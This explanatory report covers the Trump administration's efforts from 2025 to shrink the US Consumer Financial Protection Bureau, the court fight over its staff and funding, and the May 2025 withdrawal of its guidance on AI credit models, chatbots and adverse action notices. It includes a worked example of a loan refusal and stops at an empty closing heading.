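# The dismantling of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from 2025 and the fate of its AI guidance

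## The Bureau and what it had said about AI by January 2025

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, or the Bureau) is the US federal agency that writes and enforces rules for consumer finance, such as mortgages, credit cards, car loans, student loans, debt collection and credit reports. Congress created it in the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, after the 2008 financial crash. Since February 2025, the Trump administration has tried to dismiss most of its staff. It has also withdrawn much of the Bureau's published advice on the law, including its main statements on lenders that use artificial intelligence (AI) to decide who gets credit.

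Before Dodd-Frank, seven federal agencies shared the job of protecting borrowers and bank customers. The act moved many of their powers to a new agency, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It also gave the new agency further powers to enforce the law, handle complaints, promote financial education and watch markets for risks to consumers. Donald Trump and other senior officials call the agency a politicized burden on free enterprise and want it abolished, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans to slash* (2026). Democrats and the agency's defenders say that damaging it is a giveaway to industry at consumers' expense.

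The Bureau's three main tools are regulations, supervision and enforcement cases. In supervision, examiners read a lender's policies, test its systems and direct it to correct the problems they find. The Bureau's published summaries of these examinations leave out the firms' names. The Bureau has historically brought between 8 and 56 enforcement cases a year, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* of December 2026, which shares its main title with an earlier report. That is few for a market with thousands of lenders, so a good part of the Bureau's influence probably came from examinations and published interpretations of the law.

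State attorneys general, state regulators, the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the federal bank regulators also enforce parts of consumer finance law, and some statutes let consumers sue. For banks and credit unions with assets of $10 billion or less, the bank regulators, not the Bureau, enforce the law. This list of enforcers comes from the closing pages of the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). A circular is a type of Bureau guidance addressed to all these other enforcers.

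### Statute, regulation and guidance

Much of the later argument depends on whether a given sentence appears in a statute, a regulation or a guidance document. A statute is an act of Congress, and only Congress can change it. A regulation is a binding rule that an agency issues under a power Congress has given it, and the agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments before changing it. A guidance document is an agency's published interpretation of the law. It explains existing duties without creating new ones, and the agency can usually withdraw it by publishing a notice.

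In lending, the statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination and requires lenders to explain refusals. The regulation is Regulation B, which implements ECOA in detail. The Bureau also publishes Official Interpretations, a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary on Regulation B. The circulars rank below all three. Circular 2023-03 describes itself as a general statement of policy that does not "impose any legal requirements on external parties", but it records an instruction from the Bureau's director to the staff. Lenders could learn from it how Bureau lawyers would approach their cases and get a fair idea of how a state attorney general might.

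### What the law asks of a lender

ECOA forbids creditors from discriminating in any part of a credit transaction based on race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It also protects people whose income comes from public assistance and people who have used their rights under consumer credit law in good faith.

The other duty requires a lender that takes "adverse action" to give the applicant a written statement of the specific reasons, called an adverse action notice, or at least instructions on how to get one. Adverse action includes refusing an application, closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) draws on court decisions and a 1976 Senate report to set out why Congress required these notices. They were meant to discourage discrimination, since lenders would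 know they had to explain their decisions, and to help applicants improve their credit standing or correct mistakes the lender had relied on. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose the main factors that lowered a credit score they used, but doing so does not by itself satisfy ECOA.

Discrimination takes two legal forms. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, whether openly or through a stand-in for it. Disparate impact means harming a protected group through a neutral practice without sufficient justification. Suppose a mortgage lender makes no loans below $150,000. The minimum applies regardless of race, but it shuts out buyers of cheap homes, who in some cities are disproportionately Black. Under disparate impact, the lender would have to show that the minimum serves a legitimate business need,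 and it could still lose if another policy would meet that need with less harm. In January 2025, Regulation B still recognized disparate impact claims, under the name "effects test".

Machine-learning credit models, which derive their scoring rules from past lending data, make both duties harder to meet. A model that is never given an applicant's race may still combine inputs that correlate with it. It may also weigh so many inputs that the lender cannot easily tell why a particular applicant was turned down.

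### Reasons for a refusal by algorithm

In Circular 2022-03, issued on May 26, 2022, the Bureau said that a creditor must still give specific reasons for a decision when its algorithm prevents it from identifying those reasons accurately.

Most of the argument comes from existing legal text. ECOA requires lenders to state specific reasons. Regulation B adds that the statement must give the principal reasons, and that it is not enough to say the applicant fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Under the Official Interpretations, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when the applicant would not see how the factor relates to creditworthiness; the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender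 must name the factor but does not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant.

None of these provisions makes an exception for any technology. The CFPB therefore concluded that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is no defense, and that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons.

The second conclusion is the one that could burden lenders, because it means they may use a complex model only if they can explain its decisions. Lenders often rely on "post-hoc" explanation methods, which estimate after the fact how much each input affected a score. In a footnote, the Bureau said that these methods only approximate the model, that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, and that validation may be impossible with less interpretable models. It did not say how close the approximation has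 to be or what would count as proof, which was probably the harder question for a lender's engineers.

Circular 2023-03, dated September 19, 2023, addressed lenders' use of a sample form in Regulation B to explain credit denials. The form lists 23 reasons for denial plus an open-ended one, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A lender whose model relied on an unusual factor might tick the closest listed reason, but the CFPB said this does not satisfy the law if that reason is not the real one.

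Here too, the core of the reasoning was already in the regulation. Under an appendix to Regulation B, a creditor does not comply "by simply checking the closest identifiable factor listed". In the appendix's example, which dates from well before the AI era, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", even though the form offers "insufficient credit references". The lender must alter the form or use the "other" field.

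The Bureau then applied the rule more cautiously to newer kinds of data. If an algorithm rejects an applicant because of her profession, a notice citing "insufficient projected income" would "likely" be inadequate, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where he shops, "purchasing history" would likely be too vague, and the notice might have to give the type of shop, its location or the goods bought. For the shopping example, the circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

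Precision matters more here because lenders don't have to explain how a factor relates to risk. An applicant told only that her income was insufficient would not know that her occupation was the problem. The Bureau added that disclosing a factor accurately does not make it legal to use, since using it may still be discriminatory.

A careful lawyer could have found almost everything in the circulars in Regulation B and its commentary. The Bureau's own contribution was to apply those rules by addressing models that nobody can explain, demanding validation, and giving worked examples about jobs and shopping.

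### Chatbots

In June 2023, between the two circulars, the Bureau published a study of automated customer service. *Chatbots in consumer finance* (2023) reported that more than 98 million people, about 37% of the US population, used a bank's chatbot in 2022, and that all ten of the largest commercial banks had one. These figures come from a market research firm. The 98 million and 37% figures are consistent only if "population" means roughly the adult population, because 98 million is about 29% of all US residents. Most of the chatbots were simple programs that matched keywords to prepared answers, though several banks had begun to adopt or test large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. By one estimate, chatbots saved about 70 cents per customer contact.

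The failures in the study come largely from complaints that customers had sent to the Bureau. A chat agent told one customer that a dispute would be opened, but none was on file the following week. A second chat agent made the same promise, and again no dispute was opened. Another customer, with a credit card payment due that day, got stuck in a loop with a virtual assistant and expected a late fee. The Bureau called such cases "doom loops", in which the program can't handle the problem and the customer can't reach a person. It also described chatbots that gave wrong answers, crashed, or served people with limited English badly, and it warned of scammers who build fake chatbots to collect personal data.

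Such complaints show that the failures happened and how they harmed customers. The failure rate can't be worked out from them, because people whose chatbot worked had no reason to complain.

The CFPB identified three ways a chatbot could get a bank into legal trouble. It may give wrong information where a statute requires accuracy, fail to recognize that a customer is invoking a federal right (for instance, by disputing a charge in unexpected words), or fail to protect the customer's data. The Bureau only listed these risks, and according to an endnote, the study imposes no obligations and interprets no statute or regulation. As a research report, it had a different legal status from the circulars.

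### What examiners found in lenders' models

The Bureau's most detailed account of AI in lending was a special edition of *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), its regular summary of examinations. The Bureau released it on January 17, 2025, three days before Trump took office (Financial Services Perspectives, *CFPB examinations highlight fair lending risks in credit scoring models*, 2025). It covered credit card lenders and auto lenders.

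Examiners compared approvals and prices across groups at the card lenders and found disproportionately negative outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants relative to white applicants. Some of the scoring models contributed to the gap, and the analysis suggested that part of it came from how the lenders had built or used them. The examiners then looked for better models themselves, using open-source software that automatically searches for versions of a model with smaller group disparities. They kept the lender's credit strategy, type of machine learning algorithm and external configuration variables the same. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared able to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well as the original.

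That result matters for disparate impact because a lender can hardly argue that its business needs a less fair model if a fairer one predicts defaults equally well. The examiners directed the lenders to search for alternatives themselves, document the business need each model served, measure how each alternative affected accuracy and record why they chose the model they did. The lenders had begun to comply when the findings came out. The examiners did not order them to adopt the alternatives the examiners had found.

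The auto lenders' models sometimes used more than a thousand variables, many from outside traditional credit data. With that many inputs, a lender struggles to check whether one of them, or some combination, acts as a proxy for race or another protected characteristic. Examiners found that the lenders had no adequate process for reviewing variables before adding them to a model. The lenders kept a variable if, by their analysis, it improved accuracy at all, even when they had identified it as one of the most predictive of protected characteristics.

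Examiners also looked at the auto lenders' adverse action notices, which the circulars had addressed. The lenders had procedures for turning a model's score into stated reasons, but they had never validated that the procedures picked the right reasons. Examiners told them to test their methods, and the lenders submitted reports on the testing, which the Bureau was still reviewing.

Industry lawyers disliked the Bureau's framing. The Bureau had opened by declaring that consumer finance law has no exception for advanced technology. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB highlights fair lending risks in advanced credit scoring models* (2025) remarked that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody in the industry had claimed one. That is a fair criticism of the rhetoric, but it does not address the findings, which concern lenders that accepted their legal duty but had not checked whether they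 were meeting it.

Outsiders cannot check the evidence, which is a more serious weakness. The Bureau named no lender and gave no figures for the size of the disparities or the accuracy of the alternative models. It used the plural "institutions" even where a finding may have concerned only one. The findings were also examiners' conclusions, which no court had tested. They are good evidence that the problems existed at some lenders, but they give little indication of how common the problems were.

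### 2025 and 2026 in outline

In February 2025 the Bureau's new leadership ordered staff to stop work, and in April it sent layoff notices to more than 1,500 employees, about 88% of the total, according to the Washington Examiner's *Consumer watchdog agency begins sweeping layoffs and changes in operations*. On May 12, 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars, and in July Congress cut the Bureau's funding. In 2026 the Bureau changed Regulation B's provisions on disparate impact, and on June 19 a federal appeals court refused to let the administration begin a revised plan to cut about two-thirds of the staff. The administration later said it had paused its layoff plans so that Brian Johnson, the Capital One executive Trump had nominated as director, could decide whether to pursue them, according to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer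 watchdog* (2026). On December 1, 2026 GAO reported that the revised plan was still in litigation, and that retirements and voluntary departures had reduced the staff by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026.

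## Whether the administration could shut the Bureau through staffing and money

The administration's case starts with a line in Dodd-Frank that lets the director "fix the number of" the Bureau's employees. Russell Vought, the White House budget director whom Trump also made acting director of the Bureau, called it a "woke and weaponized agency" that had gone after disfavored industries and individuals. The administration argues that he may shrink the Bureau if he thinks it does too much, provided the remaining staff carry out its statutory duties. Courts have traditionally given the government wide latitude in running its own offices, and a court order freezing the workforce at its January 2025 size holds a new administration to the old one's staffing choices. The fullest version of this case is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal, for a Limited Remand*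 (2026).

The National Treasury Employees Union (NTEU), which represents the Bureau's staff, and its co-plaintiffs reply that only Congress can abolish an agency it created. Dodd-Frank requires the Bureau to maintain certain offices, including a complaints unit, a fair lending office and an office for military families, and to write certain reports. The plaintiffs argue that dismissing nearly everyone who does this work would abolish the agency without a vote in Congress.

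The administration never defended the legality of a shutdown before the trial judge, according to the National Treasury Employees Union's *Response to Motion to Modify the Stay Pending Appeal* (2026). Instead, it denied planning one. The case has therefore depended on what officials were actually doing in February 2025, and on whether a court may stop them before they complete a shutdown.

### The orders of February 2025

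Trump fired the Bureau's director, Rohit Chopra, on January 31, 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ran the agency for a week and halted new rules, guidance and enforcement activity. Vought replaced him on the evening of February 7. Judge Amy Berman Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, who heard the union's lawsuit, described what happened next in *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2025), often giving times to the minute.

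On February 8 Vought ordered staff to drop all investigations, stop all examinations of lenders and end contact with outside groups, unless he approved the work or the law required it. The same day he told the Federal Reserve, which funds the Bureau, that the Bureau needed no money for the quarter starting in April. On February 10 he ordered employees to "stand down from performing any work task" unless they got written approval through the chief legal officer, Mark Paoletta. This second order had no exception for work the law required.

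The Bureau did stop required work. Researchers stopped work on a benchmark mortgage rate that the Bureau publishes, but Paoletta exempted it that evening. The team for escalated consumer complaints was still idle on February 27, and by March 3 the public complaint database had gone nine days without new data. Paoletta also passed on Vought's instruction to cancel entire groups of contracts, including 102 in enforcement and 16 in supervision.

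The dismissals began on February 11 with about 85 probationary employees. About 130 fixed-term employees followed two days later, and the Bureau also dismissed its student loan ombudsman, a post the law requires. For the remaining staff, officials planned a reduction in force, the formal federal procedure for mass layoffs. They wanted to send the first notices, to about 1,200 people, by February 14.

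The union had sued on February 9, and Jackson set a hearing for 2 p.m. that Friday. At 1:44 p.m., a member of the layoff team pressed the government's personnel office for missing paperwork, saying the team could not wait until the close of business. Shortly after 5 p.m., the judge entered an order, agreed to by both sides, that barred layoffs until she ruled.

Preparations to close the Bureau continued anyway. On February 20 the chief operating officer, Adam Martinez, told colleagues that there would no longer be a CFPB, according to an employee who testified under a pseudonym. On the Sunday before the next hearing, Paoletta emailed all staff to say they should be doing any work required by law and did not need permission. Jackson thought the email was more likely "a charade for the Court's benefit" than a real change of heart.

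### The injunction and the April layoffs

On March 28, 2025, Jackson issued a preliminary injunction, a court order that keeps things as they are while the court decides a case. She found that officials were still carrying out a plan to close the agency entirely, that they would finish before she could rule on whether the plan was legal, and that nobody could rebuild the Bureau afterwards. The injunction required the Bureau to reinstate the people it had dismissed and preserve its data, barred further layoffs, and ended the stop-work order.

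Two weeks earlier, a federal judge in Maryland, Matthew Maddox, had denied Baltimore an injunction. According to the ABA Banking Journal, he found that neither Vought's letter to the Federal Reserve nor politicians' public statements showed a final decision to defund the Bureau. The two rulings can be reconciled because Baltimore's case was about money, while Jackson had two days of testimony and many internal emails about layoffs that officials had been hours from starting.

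The government appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 11 a three-judge panel loosened the injunction to let the Bureau dismiss employees it had found, after a "particularized assessment", to be unnecessary to its legal duties. The Bureau promptly sent layoff notices to 1,483 people, about 90% of the staff by the union's count.

Jackson suspended these layoffs on April 18. She doubted that anyone had made the required assessment, because the operation had moved so quickly, officials had apparently not consulted the heads of legally required offices, and in accounts of meetings officials seemed to care mainly about numbers. According to the National Treasury Employees Union, two of the Bureau's senior executives recognized that the agency would have ceased to exist within 60 days. On April 28 the appeals panel restored the full ban on layoffs, preferring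 that to more litigation over what "particularized assessment" meant.

### The appeal

On August 15, 2025, the panel ruled two to one for the government and set the injunction aside. The majority based its decision on who may sue and over what, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* explains. It did not hold that a president may close the Bureau.

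The majority held that employees who lose their jobs must use the separate complaints system for civil servants. Consumer groups can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency decisions, but only if they identify a specific and final decision. The majority did not consider the shutdown such a decision, because the plaintiffs had inferred it from separate acts such as emails, cancelled contracts and dismissals. It reasoned that if courts reviewed inferences of that kind, judges would be deciding what resources an agency needs, which is the executive's job.

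Judge Cornelia Pillard dissented, writing that the idea that courts are powerless to stop a president from abolishing agencies is incompatible with the separation of powers.

Under the majority's approach, a plaintiff could contest a single cancelled contract or dismissal, but winning would not preserve the agency, and by the time all the separate cases ended there might be little left to restore. Pillard's approach needs some way to tell shrinking the agency from closing it, and Dodd-Frank sets no minimum number of staff. Jackson could avoid that difficulty in March 2025 because the planned number was so low. One employee said in a declaration that senior executives had spoken of keeping only five positions required by statute.

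The panel's ruling never took effect. The judges put it on hold while the union sought a rehearing, and on December 17, 2025, the full court vacated it and agreed to hear the case en banc (before all its active judges). At the hearing on February 24, 2026, the government's lawyer argued that employees could contest their layoffs only one by one before the federal employment board. Courthouse News reported that Pillard pointed out that a pending government rule would remove layoffs from that board's jurisdiction. The lawyer answered that the rule had not taken effect and had no bearing on the case.

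In its brief to the full court, the government still insisted that there had never been a plan to close the Bureau. That was hard to believe because Vought had told the press in October 2025 that his efforts to "close down the agency" would probably succeed within two or three months.

### The money

The Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve rather than from yearly appropriations by Congress. Its director requests the amount "reasonably necessary" for its work, and the Federal Reserve must pay it, up to a cap. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024. The cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation, until July 2025, when the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law, lowered it to 6.5%.

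For the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the new cap was $466.8 million. That figure implies an adjusted base of about $7.18 billion, 12% of which would have been about $862 million. The Bureau's last budget under its previous leadership was $806.4 million, including $526.4 million for pay, so paying a full workforce would alone have exceeded the new cap.

This cut is the administration's best evidence that Congress wanted a smaller Bureau. It also fits the union's theory, since Congress made the decision. Congress could have abolished the Bureau by repealing the relevant part of Dodd-Frank, but it left the agency's duties in place, with nearly half a billion dollars a year to perform them.

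In November 2025 the administration tried to cut the Bureau's funding to zero. Under Dodd-Frank, the Federal Reserve funds the Bureau from its "combined earnings". The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded in a memorandum for Vought that there were currently no such earnings. The office interpreted earnings as profit, and the Federal Reserve had been running at a loss. Government lawyers then told Jackson that the Bureau would run out of money in early 2026 and might be unable to comply with her injunction.

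If this had worked, the administration would not have needed layoffs. Jackson rejected it on December 30. She called the government's reading of Dodd-Frank unsupported and ruled that Vought's refusal to request money violated the existing injunction. A director has some discretion over how much to request, but her ruling does not let him deprive the agency of the money it needs to operate. Because she was clarifying the injunction, this protection may last only as long as the injunction does.

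By March 2026 the Bureau was planning further draws on the Federal Reserve. It expected to need about $268.6 million for the second half of the fiscal year, or $181.1 million if it could carry out a new round of layoffs.

### The revised plan

The new layoffs appeared in a plan dated March 27, 2026, a month after Judge Patricia Millett asked at the en banc argument whether the Bureau could share its current thinking. Vought adopted the plan and declared all earlier ones "null and void", according to Mondaq's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan*. The Bureau would keep 556 employees.

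Press accounts differ on the size of the cut. Bloomberg Government's *Vought's Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026) puts it at around half of the remaining staff, while Government Executive's *Consumer watchdog agency asks court for permission to slash its workforce* (2026) puts it at two-thirds. Both are right, depending on the baseline. Going down to 556 employees would be a cut of 53% from the 1,174 the Bureau had at the time, or 68% from the 1,723 permanent positions in the previous leadership's last budget.

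| Division | Employees, March 2026 | To be kept | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | 350 | 77 | 78% |
| Operations | 255 | 133 | 48% |
| Research, monitoring and regulations | 142 | 125 | 12% |
| Enforcement | 137 | 50 | 64% |
| Consumer response and education | 127 | 90 | 29% |
| Director's office | 62 | 15 | 76% |
| Legal | 60 | 60 | 0% |
| External affairs | 30 | 5 | 83% |
| Other programs | 11 | 1 | 91% |
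| Total | 1,174 | 556 | 53% |

The largest loss would be in supervision, the division whose examiners had tested lenders' credit models. Lawyers and rule writers would mostly stay.

The U.S. Department of Justice asked the full court to let these layoffs begin immediately. The National Consumer Law Center, a plaintiff, uses the complaint database for its reports. The department said 81 people would remain to run the database and hotline, and a largely automated system would route complaints to companies. Another plaintiff, Ted Steege, whose late wife was a pastor with student loans, wanted help from the student loan ombudsman. The department said the deputy director would take on that role. It also relied on *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 Supreme Court decision that limits an injunction to what is needed to remedy the plaintiffs' own injuries.

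That last argument is serious. The National Consumer Law Center uses information from the Bureau's examinations, but it is hard to show that the Center's work depends on having 350 people in supervision instead of 77. The claim that every legal duty would still be met is weaker. A deputy director with an extra title may satisfy the requirement to have an ombudsman without having time to help many borrowers. According to the plan itself, there is growing demand for complaint assistance from congressional offices and a record number of requests for information. A union official called the idea that the Bureau could do its job with a third of the staff "laughable".

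The plan also casts doubt on what officials told the courts a year earlier. In April 2025 they said they had assessed which employees the Bureau needed, and they sent layoff notices that would have left about 200 people. In March 2026 they settled on a staff of 556. That figure partly reflects the leadership's own priorities, so it is not a strict minimum, but the gap is hard to explain if the first assessment was careful.

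The plaintiffs did not object to sending the case back to Jackson to consider the plan, but they did object to layoffs before she had done so and to the 45-day limit the government wanted to put on her.

### The June order and the wait for a director

The full court largely agreed with them on June 19. In *National Treasury Employees Union v. Vought* (2026), the D.C. Circuit refused to allow immediate layoffs, declined to set a deadline and asked Jackson to decide whether to "modify, suspend, or dissolve" the March 2025 injunction in light of the new plan, the funding cut and *CASA*. The judges kept the appeal on hold and did not rule on whether she had been right to issue the injunction. Four of them would have settled the legal questions before sending anything back. How far the executive may shrink the Bureau without Congress therefore remains undecided, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C.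 Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026) also notes. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reported that the court had upheld the injunction, which goes further than the order does.

Jackson did not review the plan. On July 10 she granted a joint request from the Bureau and the union to pause the dispute until the Senate confirms a director, who can then keep, revise or withdraw the plan. The injunction stays in force during the pause.

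The paperwork for the pause also contradicted the government's financial argument. In March the Bureau's deputy director had said it was "mathematically impossible" to meet the new cap without cutting staff, and the Justice Department had told the court that cash would run short by the last quarter of 2026. In July the Bureau's chief financial officer declared that it could operate indefinitely under the cap with its current staff, provided its spending grew no faster than a standard index of labor costs. The officer credited savings, efficiencies and staff departures, according to the National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026).

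A rough calculation supports the later statement. The old budget allowed about $305,000 in pay costs per authorized position. At that rate, 1,174 employees would cost about $359 million a year, leaving about $108 million under the cap for everything else. That is tight, but it means any further layoffs would be a choice by the Bureau's leaders.

The injunction stops layoffs, but employees can still leave. The drop in staff of almost 40% that GAO reported would leave a little over 1,000 employees in July 2026. In May the Bureau said it would reassign everyone to its Washington headquarters, a move likely to drive resignations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The July pause does not restrict the Bureau's plans to bring staff back to the office.

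In June 2026 Trump picked Brian Johnson as director. Johnson had been the Bureau's deputy director during Trump's first term, with considerable say over what it worked on (Sweet, 2026, *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson*). At his confirmation hearing on July 23, he did not reveal specific plans for the agency (Berry, 2026, *CFPB pick Johnson eludes Democrats in confirmation hearing*). The Senate Banking Committee approved him on September 17 by 13 votes to 11, along party lines. Reuters reported that Democrats considered him too close to the industry and objected that the White House had turned to him only after trying to destroy the Bureau.

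The full Senate had apparently not voted on Brian Johnson by early December, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, called for his swift confirmation in *Support for the Nomination of Brian Johnson* (2026). If the Senate confirms him, the two sides must report to Jackson within two days. If there is still no director by January 3, 2027, they must tell her the next day whether the pause should continue.

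## Whether withdrawing the guidance changed what firms must do

While litigation over the Bureau's staff continued, Vought withdrew much of its published guidance with a single notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice did not change ECOA or Regulation B, so a lender that uses an algorithm to turn people down must still tell them the real reasons. The lender now has less official guidance on what that requires, and less reason to expect the Bureau to check.

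### The notice of May 12, 2025

On April 11, 2025, Vought told staff to review all the Bureau's guidance and flag the documents worth keeping. A month later he withdrew 67 of them: eight policy statements, seven interpretive rules, 13 advisory opinions and 39 other documents, mostly circulars and bulletins.

In the CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), Vought gave three reasons for withdrawing the guidance and presented each as sufficient by itself. First, the Bureau would now issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced compliance costs, and leaving the old documents in force during the review risked "unnecessary and illegal compliance burdens". Second, the Bureau had no pressing need for guidance because it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, since other federal agencies and the states do similar work. Third,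 the documents were generally non-binding, so nobody had a strong claim to rely on them, and the Bureau did not intend to prioritize action against firms that departed from them. Vought considered the effect on regulated firms but did not discuss the effect on borrowers.

He added that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" and that the Bureau might reissue some documents. The Bureau had reissued none of its circulars on AI by April 2, 2026, when the law firm Morgan Lewis last updated its *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

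The list includes Circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03, on explaining credit refusals, and two later circulars that bear on AI. In Circular 2024-06, on background dossiers and algorithmic scores in hiring, the Bureau had argued that the Fair Credit Reporting Act covers companies that sell workplace tracking technology, including AI-generated scores, and employers who use the results. Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Revokes Guidance in Sweeping Rollback of Agency Policies and Priorities* (2025) criticized this as a unilateral attempt to overturn Federal Trade Commission guidance from 2011. Circular 2024-01 dealt with websites and other digital intermediaries that steer customers toward particular financial products. These two later circulars took contested positions, so withdrawing them may have changed more than withdrawing the credit circulars, which mostly restated Regulation B.

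The list looks more like a bulk clearance than the result of 67 separate reviews. It includes a 2013 bulletin on car loans that Congress had already overturned in 2018. It also includes both a 2020 opinion on wage advances and the January 2025 document that had rescinded it. But Morgan Lewis counted at least 33 guidance documents that Vought left in place, including a circular on credit card rewards.

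### Three views of the withdrawal

The Bureau's main complaint was about procedure. According to Vought, many of the documents adopted interpretations that conflicted with the statute and imposed burdens on firms without the public comment that a regulation requires. Guidance can burden firms even though, as Vought noted, it does not bind anyone, because ignoring it can be risky when the agency's examiners follow it. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) states that the documents' "mere presence" had shaped business practices and risk modeling, even if the current Bureau did not act on them.

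The complaint about the lack of public comment applies to only a small part of the credit circulars. Their central rule comes from Regulation B and its Official Interpretations, which went through public comment. A lender could fairly say that it never had a chance to comment on what the Bureau added, such as the demand that lenders validate their explanation methods.

Consumer advocates replied that Vought had not shown the documents to be wrong. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a plaintiff in the staffing case, publishes legal treatises that borrowers' lawyers use. NCLC (2025) described the withdrawal as a pause in the Bureau's use of the documents and found no criticism of any specific interpretation in it. But Vought did object in a footnote to a 2023 opinion that large banks would probably break the law by charging customers a fee for account information. He pointed out that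 the statute does not mention fees. He made no such objection to the AI circulars.

Christine Hines of the National Association of Consumer Advocates told Bloomberg Law that banks might miss some of the certainty the documents gave them (*CFPB to Withdraw 67 Guidance Documents in Trump Pullback*). Borrowers lose some certainty too, because an applicant's lawyer can no longer cite the federal regulator's published statement that a vague reason would probably not be enough, and has to build that argument from the regulation.

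Some industry lawyers shared the worry about certainty. Law360's *CFPB's Guidance Withdrawal Deepens Industry Uncertainty* (2025) noted that Vought had offered several possible grounds for withdrawal without matching them to documents. A firm may need to change its practices if the Bureau withdrew a document because it misread the statute, but can carry on if the document was correct but unnecessary. Firms had to sort the 67 documents themselves, which the article called a significant compliance burden, although the notice was meant to reduce such burdens. Morgan Lewis considered some of the withdrawn guidance overbroad but other parts useful to industry, such as an opinion on which disclosure rules apply to private refinancing of federal student loans.

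In The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Regulatory Rollback* (2025), Chris Willis and Lori Sommerfield of the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke agreed on "goodbye and good riddance" to both credit circulars. Willis saw the 2022 circular as a warning to lenders about machine learning, after the Bureau had signaled a friendlier attitude in Trump's first term, and the 2023 circular as a sign of the Bureau's hostility to new kinds of data. His main objection was that lenders had relied for decades on the short, general reasons in Regulation B's sample forms, and that the Bureau had contradicted those forms without rulemaking.

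This argument has some merit, because many of the listed reasons are broad, and a lender that uses the forms properly complies. But Willis overstated what the Bureau had asked for. Willis said lenders would have had to name the exact transaction, the merchant and even the date, whereas the CFPB had asked only for details such as the type of shop, "as appropriate". The circular's example about an applicant's profession also had a precedent in the forms, since a sample letter for scored applications in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* already gives "Type of occupation" as a reason.

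Willis also said that few lenders had adopted such detailed reasons and that the Bureau had not taken action against any that hadn't. If so, the withdrawal changed little in those lenders' daily practice. But the Bureau had applied pressure in examinations, and that pressure will ease if it makes its planned cuts to supervision.

### A loan refused over spending

Suppose that a lender scores applicants on three factors and refuses anyone with fewer than 148 points. The numbers here are invented.

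| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for applicants who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48 | 50 | 2 |
| Repayment record | 62 | 60 | None |
| Spending pattern | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Total | 125 | 150 | 25 |

The lender turns her down and ticks "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested", a box on one of the sample forms.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Official Interpretations, suggests that a lender can find the right reasons by picking the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of applicants who narrowly passed. Here that factor is spending. With average points for spending, she would have scored 150 and got the loan, whereas average points for income would have raised her score only to 127, which is still a fail.

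The notice is unlawful because it leaves out the main reason, and a court can reach that conclusion without the circulars. The Bureau kept the provisions on accurate reasons when it changed Regulation B in 2026. CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal rules, still showed the appendix's rule against ticking the closest box in a copy of the regulation it checked on August 24, 2026.

It is less clear what the lender should have written. "Spending pattern" would name the right factor, but judging by the Bureau's shopping example, it would probably have been too vague under the 2023 circular. Without the circular, the lender could reasonably argue that "spending pattern" is no less informative than "length of residence", which the commentary accepts as a reason.

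The applicant's lawyer could respond by citing the appendix's example of bank references, where the stated category is wrong because it is broader than what the lender considered. If the model counted only purchases at pawn shops, "spending pattern" is also too broad. If it scored all her spending, the phrase may be accurate, and the dispute is over whether it is "specific" enough. The circular would have supported the applicant's position on that question, which is now unsettled.

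Machine-learning models make the reasons harder to identify. In the table, each factor has its own points, so anyone can see which one lowered the score most. In a complex model, the effect of spending may depend on income, age of accounts and hundreds of other inputs, and two explanation methods may rank the reasons differently. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the scorecard methods it describes, but does not explain how to apply that test to a model without separate points for each factor. With the 2022 circular withdrawn, no CFPB guidance expressly requires lenders to validate their explanation methods, but a prudent lender would keep testing them because a lender whose method picks the wrong reason still violates the rule.

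### What each side can rely on now

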